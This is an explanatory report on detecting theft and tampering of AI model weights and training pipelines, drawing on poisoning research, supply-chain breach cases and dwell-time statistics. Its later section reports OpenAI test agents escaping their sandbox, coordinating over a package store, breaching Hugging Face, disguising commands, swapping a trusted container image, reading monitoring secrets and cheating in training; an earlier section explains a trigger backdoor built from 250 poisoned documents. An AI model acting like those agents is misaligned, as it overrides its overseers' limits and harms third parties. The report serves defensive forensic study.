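# Detecting silent compromise of AI model weights and training pipelines after the fact

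## What can be stolen from an AI developer, or altered, without anyone noticing?

An AI system is silently compromised when someone copies or alters the model, or the data and software behind it, and the developer doesn't notice at the time. Intruders can stay hidden for months in ordinary computer networks like the ones AI developers run. Developers also use these networks to store model weights, which are large files of numbers that no person wrote or can read. Anyone who investigates a compromise long afterwards has to work from what survives, which may be logs, saved files, training records and the model's behaviour.

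A large language model turns its input into text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The learned numbers in that calculation are the model's weights, and whoever holds them can run the model. In a 2024 report on protecting weights, the US research institute RAND called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because they condense large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

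In information security, theft is a breach of confidentiality and tampering is a breach of integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that developers and governments have given tampering far less attention than theft. Both can happen at every step of making a model.

### How a model is made, and what is exposed at each step

A training pipeline is the data, code, software packages, machines and settings that produce a model, and most developers keep theirs private. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), however, a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models along with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints, each a copy of the weights at one point in training. The largest model has about 379 billion weights, which fill 758 gigabytes at two bytes each.

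Building a model starts with collecting data. The K2 team trained on web pages, mathematics, code and other text, including about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text generated by other models. An intruder can copy collections that took great effort to assemble and clean. An attacker can also add, delete or relabel examples, sometimes without breaking in, since developers take much of their text from public websites where attackers can plant their own. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outside attacker cannot control whether the planted text survives the developer's filters or affects the model as intended. An insider is more likely to succeed because they can study the filters or replace them with worse ones.

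In pretraining, the next stage, software adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 450,000 such steps. A thief can take know-how at this stage, as well as data and half-finished weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that valuable techniques reside in code, documents and people, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. File logs would not record that kind of leak. An attacker with access to the training code can also change what the run produces. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the random number generator and third-party libraries among the things such an attacker might modify.

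A malicious restart or change of settings could easily pass for maintenance. The K2 team rolled back the pretraining of its largest model 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, because hardware failed or the training error jumped. The team distinguishes automatic restarts from deliberate human changes to settings, data or code, and an investigator would need records that do the same.

During the run, the K2 system wrote a checkpoint about every 250 steps and copied completed ones to Amazon's cloud storage, and each copy is another place the model could be stolen from. To save space, the team deleted older checkpoints over time and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps, which limits what anyone can reconstruct later. In the largest model's pretraining, 5,000 steps cover about 168 billion tokens, so an investigator who trusted one surviving checkpoint but suspected the next would have that much text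 to search.

Developers then train the model further on smaller and more selective data, a process called fine-tuning. For its largest model, the K2 team made five specialist versions by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the successful behaviour. The team combined the weights of the five versions into one model, which took a few minutes, and then fine-tuned that model on demonstrations. Commercial developers mostly use private data for these late stages, and Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less strictly than public text. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue employee or a rogue AI model could corrupt at this stage, including the reinforcement learning environments, the evaluations and the AI systems that do the scoring.

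Tampering can also pass from one model to another. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that a merged checkpoint inherits from every checkpoint that went into it. A distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a teacher model, depends on its teacher in a similar way. An investigator who examined only the last round of fine-tuning could miss tampering with one of these source models.

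Finally, the developer puts the weights on servers that answer users' requests. A thief can copy the weights from those servers. An outsider can instead collect the model's answers and use them to train another model, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale. Someone who can write to the servers can replace the approved weights with a poisoned set trained elsewhere, or change the standing instructions that accompany each user's request.

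### Why theft and tampering leave different traces

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of an organisation, leaves the developer's weights unchanged, so examining them cannot reveal that a second copy exists. Investigators can look for evidence in records of who opened the file and how much data left the network, or in the copy itself if someone publishes it or offers it as a service. Either source may be unavailable, because organisations delete old logs and a thief who runs the model in private leaves investigators no copy to compare with the original.

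Tampering does change something the developer still has. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the altered line and read it, but model weights can't be read that way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, borrows a colleague's description of generative AI systems as "grown more than they are built", and writes that looking inside them shows vast matrices of billions of numbers. Training adjusts weights throughout the file, so a clean run and a poisoned one both produce numbers that look unremarkable. Banerjee and Aarne similarly write that security tools can flag modified code, while a poisoned dataset becomes part of what the model has learned.

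Crude edits to the weights are easier to find. If an attacker sets many of them to zero, the zeros are visible, and if the attacker adds random noise, the model's error jumps above the value the developer logged for that checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne therefore rank direct modification below poisoned data as a threat. Their argument applies better to crude sabotage than to skilled edits, because a careful attacker would try to keep the model's overall error unchanged. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats inserting a backdoor directly into the weights as a separate threat.

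Checking whether a file has changed at all is simpler. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and a change to even one of the 379 billion numbers would produce a different hash. An investigator can compare two hashes without understanding anything about the model, but needs a reference hash computed before the change and stored where the intruder could not overwrite it. Banerjee and Aarne note that no stable reference exists during training, because the weights keep changing.

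A matching hash shows only that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. If that earlier file was already poisoned, the hash will still match. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which describes a system that records hashes of models and data during training, acknowledges that a malicious but valid dataset would evade detection. A digital signature also proves who approved the file, but it has the same limit.

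### A backdoor made with 250 documents

Poisoning means planting training examples that give a model behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the aim is a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues built a simple and fairly harmless backdoor. They trained models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and included in the training data a few documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The finished models wrote gibberish when the phrase appeared in a prompt and normal text otherwise.

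At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and perplexity rose by more than 200 in every model trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

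These models would look normal in an ordinary evaluation that did not include the trigger. Testing phrases similar to the trigger would not help much either. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, but similar-looking phrases generally did not. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, so a late checkpoint may show less of it than an early one. The figure of 250 can still only be extrapolated to models with hundreds of billions of weights, or to behaviour subtler than gibberish.

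Some alterations are easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne expect performance tests to reveal sabotage that makes a model less capable, and repeated questions on political topics to reveal a general slant. They worry most about what they call secret loyalties, where a model serves an attacker's interests across many situations without needing a trigger. They judged that models at the time were not yet capable of this.

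Detection also depends on the investigator's access. An investigator with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs, while one with white-box access can read the weights and follow the calculations inside. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box tests unlikely to uncover a backdoor and say that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss. A developer that suspects tampering with its own model has white-box access, as well as the model's data and code, but a developer that suspects someone else's service of running a stolen copy usually has only black-box access.

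### What a clean result is worth

Any test for compromise can miss a real case or raise a false alarm over a clean one. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the test flags. At a rate of 1%, a test applied to the 380 K2-Horizon checkpoints would flag about four of them even if nobody had tampered with any.

When a small amount of poisoned text is enough to compromise a model, even a filter that misses very little may let enough through. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. They assume that roughly 250 poisoned documents would still be enough at that scale. To get that many past the filter, an attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the total. They also assume that the filter never discards clean text by mistake, which no real filter achieves.

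A clean test result means less if the test often misses backdoors. Suppose investigators put the chance of a backdoor at 10% before running a test with a 1% false alarm rate. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the test misses 10% of backdoors, but only to 9.6% if it misses 95%. In both cases, the investigators could truthfully say they found no evidence of tampering.

Company statements sometimes distinguish between finding no evidence of tampering and verifying that there was none. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the AI model hosting platform published after an intrusion, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but describes the company's container images and published software packages as "verified clean". "No evidence" means that a search found nothing, so its value depends on where people looked. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging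 Face Incident in Plain English* similarly notes that finding no bulk copying in the company logs under review does not establish that no data left.

Evidence can be missing even when a theft is certain. Intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into customers' email, but Microsoft (2023) had no logs with specific evidence of the key being stolen, because it had not kept them long enough. Microsoft later reduced its account of the theft to a leading hypothesis, according to BTW Media. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that there were no confirmed and publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, but that count would not include a theft that nobody detected.

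Before claiming evidence of *no* tampering, an investigator needs an earlier checkpoint, dataset or code state to compare against, and good reason to think nobody altered it. The comparison has to cover every component that could have carried the change, for the whole period when an intruder may have had access. The logs and reference hashes must also have been out of the intruder's reach, since attackers may tamper with forensic records, which Cisco's framework lists as a separate threat. If exact comparison is impossible and the investigator relies on a backdoor test, somebody must have measured how often that test misses backdoors of the relevant kind.

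Good record-keeping can meet these conditions for a code repository or a finished weights file, but they are much harder to meet for text from the public web, which may already have been poisoned when it was collected.

Some of the evidence in the table below exists only if the developer prepared for it. A watermark is a mark that the developer puts into a model or its outputs to recognise them later. A canary is a planted file, model or text with no legitimate use, so its reappearance signals a breach. A fingerprint is a feature that identifies a model and its descendants, and it may arise without planning.

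| Compromise | Evidence that could reveal it months later | What that evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Records of file access and outgoing transfers; a model elsewhere with the same watermark or fingerprint | Logs that still exist; a thief who exposes the copy |
| Stolen data | Access and transfer records; a canary that reappears; another model that reproduces private text | Logs that still exist; distinctive material in the data |
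| Altered data | A hash mismatch; an unexplained entry in the change history; the planted examples; triggered behaviour in the model | A copy or hash from before the change; some idea of what to look for |
| Altered training code | Differences from a trusted version of the code or its packages; a repeated stretch of training that gives a different result | Complete version history; saved checkpoints, data order and settings |
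| Swapped weights | A served file whose hash differs from that of the approved file; unexplained changes in behaviour | An approved hash that the intruder could not overwrite |

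## How long do breaches of software suppliers go unnoticed, and who finds them?

Too few compromises of AI developers are public to give a meaningful average time to discovery, so the best evidence comes from ordinary companies. Investigators call the time between an intruder's entry and discovery "dwell time". The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident response firm Mandiant, reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the breaches Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days a year earlier.

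That median includes both attackers who reveal themselves and attackers who try to stay hidden. Ransomware gangs have to contact their victims to get paid, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim first learned of the breach from the attackers. Spies try to avoid detection, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Someone who copied model weights or altered a training run would probably also try to stay hidden, so the espionage figure is more relevant here. Intrusions that used the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware averaged 393 days.

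Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outside party told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in the remaining 14%. The median dwell time was 25 days when an outsider reported the breach and nine days when the victim found it, according to CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026). Careful intruders avoid a company's alarms, so the breaches left for outsiders to find are probably harder to detect, and the gap does not prove that internal monitoring shortens a breach.

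Mandiant's figures cover only targeted attacks that its own consultants investigated during 2025. Those investigations took more than 500,000 hours (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026), so the sample is large, but it isn't random. It leaves out breaches that companies handled themselves or hired one of Mandiant's competitors to investigate, and any that nobody discovered. High-tech companies made up 17% of the cases, the largest share of any industry, but the headline figures don't separate software suppliers or AI developers from the rest.

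### Five compromised suppliers

An intruder who alters a supplier's software can reach the supplier's customers through an ordinary download or update. Each customer who receives the altered software has a chance to notice the change.

FireEye, a US security company, uncovered the compromise of the software maker SolarWinds while investigating a breach of its own network. In late November 2020, its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, but this employee had not registered the second phone, according to *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). More than 100 people worked on the investigation. They exhausted almost every other lead before taking apart Orion, the SolarWinds network management software that FireEye used. The team went through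 50,000 lines of source code, according to an executive at FireEye's incident response arm cited in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). The team found malicious code in Orion's updates and told SolarWinds on 12 December.

The intruders had started much earlier. They made test changes to Orion in October 2019, described as a dry run in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response*, from the US Congress's audit office, GAO. They began inserting the real malicious code on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems that June, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. Anyone inspecting those systems that autumn might have found nothing wrong, but customers still had the altered updates on their servers, and FireEye could examine its own copy.

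Codecov, whose software measures how much of a program its tests cover, learned of its breach from a customer. Its customers run a Codecov script automatically when they build and test their own software. An intruder began altering the script on 31 January 2021, according to *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. On 1 April, a customer computed the script's hash and saw that it differed from the one on GitHub, according to Codecov's *Apr 2021 Post Mortem* (2021). Codecov fixed the script immediately but did not notify customers until 15 April. The breach therefore went unnoticed for 60 days, and customers who relied on Codecov's warning learned of it after 74 days.

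In 2022, an employee of 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, installed another company's trading program, X_TRADER, on a personal computer. Intruders had already tampered with the program. They stole the employee's credentials, used them to enter 3CX's network, and eventually altered its desktop application. From 22 March 2023, security software on customers' computers flagged the application for behaving like malware. Some customers and 3CX staff initially suspected a false alarm. On 29 March, the security firm CrowdStrike publicly identified an attack, and 3CX confirmed it the next day.

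XZ Utils is free file compression software included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in October 2021, gained its maintainer's trust and became a maintainer too. On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with hidden code that could give an attacker control of certain servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of a database on a test machine when he noticed that failed remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He also remembered odd error messages from a memory-checking tool some weeks earlier. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the altered version reached most of the stable Linux releases that companies run on their servers.

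In June 2025, attackers gained access to the server hosting the website of Notepad++, a text editor, and later used that access to send altered updates to selected users. On 23 October, a user called soft-parsley reported in a forum thread, Notepad++ Community's *autoupdater and connection temp.sh* (2025), that the updater had started an unfamiliar program that collected details about the computer and sent them to an outside address. The user's Notepad++ files matched the official ones, and one helper recognized the danger but attributed it to a takeover of the user's own machine rather than to the compromised web host.

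Hostinger, the web host for Notepad++, identified suspicious activity on 1 December 2025. Routine maintenance on 2 September appears to have shut the attackers out of the server, but they kept credentials that could have let them redirect update requests until 2 December. By early December, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of three organisations with breaches that began through Notepad++, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*. Notepad++'s maintainer, Don Ho, publicly confirmed the compromise on 2 February 2026. In soft-parsley's thread, Ho wrote that an incident response team had spent a week on about 400 gigabytes of server logs. The team saw signs of an intrusion but found no file hashes, domains or network addresses that other victims could search for.

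| Supplier | Entry | Discovery | Who noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | January 2019; malicious code from 20 February 2020 | 12 December 2020 | FireEye, a customer | An unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account, followed by analysis of the code | About 23 months from entry; 296 days from the malicious code |
| Codecov | 31 January 2021 | 1 April 2021 | A customer | A script whose hash did not match the published one | 60 days |
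| 3CX | 2022 | 22–29 March 2023 | Customers and security firms | Security software flagged the application's behaviour | Roughly 3 to 15 months |
| XZ Utils | October 2021, first contribution; 24 February 2024, malicious version | 29 March 2024 | Andres Freund, a user | Slow logins that used too much processing power | 29 months from the first contribution; 34 days from the malicious version |
| Notepad++ | June 2025 | 23 October 2025, user report; 1 December 2025, web host | A user, then the web host | The updater started an unfamiliar program | About 4 months to the report; 5 to 6 to the host's discovery |

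### What gave the intruders away

The supplier did not raise the first alarm in any of these five cases. That is worse than in Mandiant's cases, where the victim found the evidence 52% of the time. But five breaches are too few to give a rate, and these may be famous partly because outsiders found them and published what they knew.

Only the Codecov customer was running a check designed to reveal a changed file. FireEye's alert concerned its own accounts and did not point to SolarWinds. Freund was benchmarking a database. At 3CX and Notepad++, a trusted program did something its normal function did not require. Most of these signals had innocent explanations that were more likely than an attack, and the breaches were found because someone kept investigating after considering those explanations.

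Others saw signs of the SolarWinds attack earlier and did not recognise them. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that were probably related. In one of them, it investigated with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the malicious code. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that on 5 October 2020 Palo Alto Networks' security software blocked a malicious program on one of the company's own SolarWinds servers. Staff isolated the server, investigated and told SolarWinds, but thought it was an isolated incident. FireEye found the cause two months later.

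FireEye's analysis of the malicious code showed other companies which internet domain it contacted, so they could search their existing records for it. Unit 42 searched its network records and found requests to the domain from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. FireEye's discovery let many other companies date their own exposure months after the fact.

Such searches can also give false reassurance. Early public reports on the Notepad++ attack described only the malware used in October 2025. According to Kaspersky (2026), the attackers had used different addresses and programs from July to September, so organisations that searched only for the October traces could have missed an earlier infection. Kaspersky saw attacks on only about a dozen machines. The attackers never sent most users an altered update, so those users could have checked their computers thoroughly and found nothing.

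### Why measured delays run low

Dwell time can be measured only for breaches that somebody discovers. A medical study can count a patient who is still alive at the end as having survived at least that long, but breach statistics can't make a similar allowance for undiscovered breaches because nobody knows how many there are.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose breaches begin at an even rate over the past 365 days and the delay before discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 400 days, so an undiscovered breach has the same chance of discovery every day, however old it is. The true median delay is 400 × ln 2, or about 277 days.

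A breach that began *s* days ago has a probability of 1 − e^(−*s*/400) of having been found by today. That is about 7% for a breach that began 30 days ago and 60% for one that began a year ago. Averaged over all starting dates in the year, the share found is

1 − (400/365) × (1 − e^(−365/400)) ≈ 0.34.

About 34% of the breaches have been discovered, and short delays are overrepresented among them. A breach with a delay of 300 days has been discovered only if it began in the first 65 days of the year, while one with a delay of 10 days could have begun at almost any time. The number of discovered breaches with a delay of *d* days is therefore proportional to (365 − *d*) × e^(−*d*/400), and half of them have a delay of less than about 86 days. An estimate of the typical delay based only on these breaches would be less than a third of the true value.

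Waiting alone would improve the estimate. Two years later, about 89% of the same breaches would have come to light, and the median delay for those found would be about 237 days.

Mandiant's figures are less affected by this bias because the firm groups breaches by when it investigated them, so a breach in its 2025 figures may have begun in 2023. This grouping would remove the bias if breaches had begun at a steady rate for many years and were all eventually discovered. But some are never discovered, and when quiet intrusions become more common, investigators first see the recent ones that were discovered quickly. The market for stolen AI models is young, so AI developers are closer to the worked example than companies that spies have targeted for decades.

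This makes changes in the median hard to interpret. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days to the number of espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who also had a median dwell time of 122 days. The median would also rise if companies got better at uncovering old intrusions, even though their security had improved.

The recorded starting date can also be too late, since investigators date a break-in by the earliest trace they find. SolarWinds first dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. In May 2021, its chief executive revised that to January 2019, as Tucker reported in *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (2021). The change raised the estimated dwell time from about 15 months to 23. If a company has deleted its older logs, investigators may never find the true date.

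### Which lessons apply to model weights

An AI developer's network has employee accounts, servers and suppliers' software like any other company's, so dwell times for ordinary espionage are a reasonable guide to how long an intruder could remain there. An alert about an unfamiliar phone would be as useful to an AI developer as to any other company. In 122 days, the median length of an espionage intrusion, a developer could fine-tune or merge an altered model several times and pass the alteration on to later models.

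The lessons from tampered software also apply directly to the code in a training pipeline, because investigators can read that code, compare it with a trusted version and rebuild the programs from it. Reading the source code alone may not be enough. At SolarWinds, the intruders' tool inserted malicious code while the company was building Orion, and part of the malicious code in XZ Utils was in the published download but not in the project's public source repository. Investigators can look for such changes by building the program from trusted source code on a clean machine and comparing the result with what the supplier shipped.

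The closest equivalent for a model is to train it again, which costs vastly more than rebuilding a program. A mismatch between two builds of a carefully prepared program is strong evidence of a problem, but two training runs can produce different weights even when nobody has interfered, because the order of calculations can vary slightly.

The hash check that exposed the Codecov breach would also work on finished weights, because it works on any file. The reference hash must be out of an intruder's reach, though. The customer caught the change to Codecov's script only because the intruder hadn't also changed the hash on GitHub.

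Weights differ most from software once someone suspects tampering. FireEye's analysts could take Orion apart to learn what the malicious code did and which domain it contacted. Weights contain no such code, and a backdoor in them need not include any domain or file name that other companies could search for. The XZ Utils case is partly similar, because Jia Tan hid much of the malicious code in binary test files that reviewers had little reason to open and could not read as source code. But once Freund raised the alarm, experts could extract that code and study it as a program.

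Altered model weights would also lack some of the other signals of a software breach. The XZ Utils code slowed logins because it gave the computer extra work. If an attacker changes the values of a model's weights but not its structure, the model does essentially the same number of calculations for each token, so there would be no comparable delay. Weights also don't start programs or contact outside servers by themselves, as the Notepad++ updater did. A model that can use software tools might do these things, but its developer would then have to tell a planted behaviour from an ordinary mistake.

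How a developer distributes its model also affects who can investigate. If it publishes the weights, users' copies may preserve evidence after an intruder has restored the original, as FireEye's copy of Orion did. If it runs the model on its own servers, customers see only the answers. If an intruder sent altered answers to a few chosen customers, as the Notepad++ attackers did with updates, the other customers might see nothing unusual.

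A developer's customers are even less help when someone steals the weights without changing them, because they would have nothing to notice. In all five supplier breaches, by contrast, altered software was in circulation, and outsiders noticed its effects or the intrusion it made possible.

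## Which late-discovered compromises are on record at AI companies?

In the best-documented case of late discovery at an AI company, AI agents that OpenAI had built and was testing got out of their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had seen related activity in late May, but the company did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July. Less is public about the known cases at other AI companies, which include thefts by outsiders and an employee, an alleged sabotage of training runs, and breaches that began with a supplier. None is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's model weights.

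### How OpenAI missed its own agents

OpenAI was testing agents, which are language models that work through tasks by running commands and using software tools. The agents were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and the test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, and had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to store and distribute software packages.

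According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory, a package store, on 20 April, during earlier training runs. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the disallowed internet access at about that time, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

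On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones are open. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

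The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that revealed the administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had internet access again on 8 July.

The intruders were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access, then announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

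An alert on 19 July about unusual activity by internal accounts connected with Artifactory led OpenAI to the answer. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own breach. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same incident.

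OpenAI reached that realisation 55 days after its internal team's first observation and 23 days after the June alert. Both periods are shorter than the 122-day median for espionage in Mandiant's cases, but these intruders made little effort to be quiet. A human spy copying a weights file would have no reason to crash a server. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board in under a week.

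OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts, but staff treated each one as a local problem with a test, much as Palo Alto Networks treated its blocked SolarWinds malware as an isolated incident. OpenAI now monitors its agents' written reasoning more widely and says the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after learning what these agents had done, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar kind of intrusion.

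The earliest known date of the activity has also moved back. In Willison's timeline, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, an agent discovered on 8 May that it could write files to Artifactory. OpenAI's report three weeks later dated the first file to 20 April.

In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. No one had recognised the probing for about four months. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI had already disclosed the use of a stolen credential on 13 May, but that researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI had described. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence linking it to the July breach.

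### Rebuilding about 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July 2026. Hugging Face's investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups.

Much of the evidence came from the agents' own logs. Hugging Face retrieved some of these while expelling the agents, from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, according to the company summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators then matched the logs with records from Hugging Face's own servers. A company that discovered such a breach months later would probably have found the outside machine wiped or gone. Even with these logs, the total counts only the actions that investigators could recover, and the agents may have taken others.

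The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets they had handled, such as passwords and access tokens. Investigators found the rest in the same logs after reproducing the encryption key, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. A company that stopped at the first search would have left most of the exposed secrets in use.

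Hugging Face used AI to read the logs. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

Speed is easier to confirm than accuracy. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. There was too much text to read by hand, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They also acknowledge their data missed a small fraction of the activity.

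Wijk and colleagues found that the agent had successfully disguised some of its commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two findings may concern different records. Either way, investigators would need a separate log of the commands that actually ran, kept where the agents could not change it.

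### What the companies established about tampering

Hugging Face has the strongest evidence against tampering for its container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and for its published software packages. According to noze, the hashes of both matched the expected values.

The agents had gained permission to change some source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes. According to Dubach, it found only that no unauthorised change shipped to users. Dubach's account fits better with what OpenAI reported a month later. On 13 July, agents modified a private Hugging Face code repository, proposed the change for inclusion and triggered the repository's automated tests. The proposal was closed and the working copy deleted before anything reached a release. Anyone who later compared only the current code with a trusted version would see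 no difference. To find the change, they would need the history of proposals, deletions and test runs.

Hugging Face also found that the agents had not affected public models or datasets, apart from reading five customer datasets that seemed to be connected with the test. The agents did upload files to public datasets to store stolen material and pass instructions, so the finding concerns the models and datasets that other people rely on. Noze mentions matching hashes only for the images and packages, so the evidence on models and datasets seems to be mainly that investigators found no sign of unauthorised changes. Such changes can be hard to recognise because the agents held 14 users' access tokens, and a change made with a stolen token looks like the user's own work.

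OpenAI found tampering in its own systems. Starting on 9 July, an agent worked to replace a container image in the cache where Artifactory keeps local copies of outside files, and it succeeded in storing its own image under the name of a trusted one. Any test machine that later requested the trusted image could have received and run the agent's version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the image. In its report, OpenAI does not identify the records it used for the second finding or say how complete they were. The image may have been available for up to 11 days before OpenAI cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory.

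*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on 19 July the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these to interfere with its monitoring, but their access makes a lack of evidence in that tool's records less reassuring.

By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped working with the research model's family and locked down the weights. On 29 July, it found another checkpoint from the family still in light use. It then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the other copies it could find and began replacing the keys that protected them. OpenAI took these measures to contain a model that had behaved dangerously, and its report includes no finding on whether anyone had copied or altered the weights. The late discovery of the checkpoint shows that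 even a model's owner may not know where every copy is.

The agents' behaviour had probably already affected the weights in another way. OpenAI began training the research model in June, while agents could still use Artifactory's message board and internet access. The company later reviewed the training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as it went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. One agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied the answer and received credit for it.

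A flaw in the training environment had an effect similar to poisoning, though no attacker planned it. OpenAI had kept its agents' written reasoning, so it could find the pattern afterwards by searching millions of attempts at tasks. On 25 July, it also stopped training and using models derived from this one, which may have inherited the behaviour.

Outside confirmation of this is limited. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. Wijk and colleagues took no payment for their review apart from free use of OpenAI's models. Their review focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the accuracy of OpenAI's report.

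### Thefts and sabotage by insiders

Google took much longer to discover that one of its engineers, Linwei Ding, was stealing files. US prosecutors say Ding began uploading confidential documents to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued for about a year. The documents described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. In early December 2023, Google noticed a separate upload and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying the files had been deleted. Later that month, Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It searched its older network records only after that, and found the uploads about 19 months after the first one.

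Google still had the records it needed to reconstruct the theft, but nobody had reason to search them until the company got a clue from outside its network. Prosecutors made the case public in March 2024 when they charged Ding, an engineer, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. As far as the public case shows, the stolen files included no model weights.

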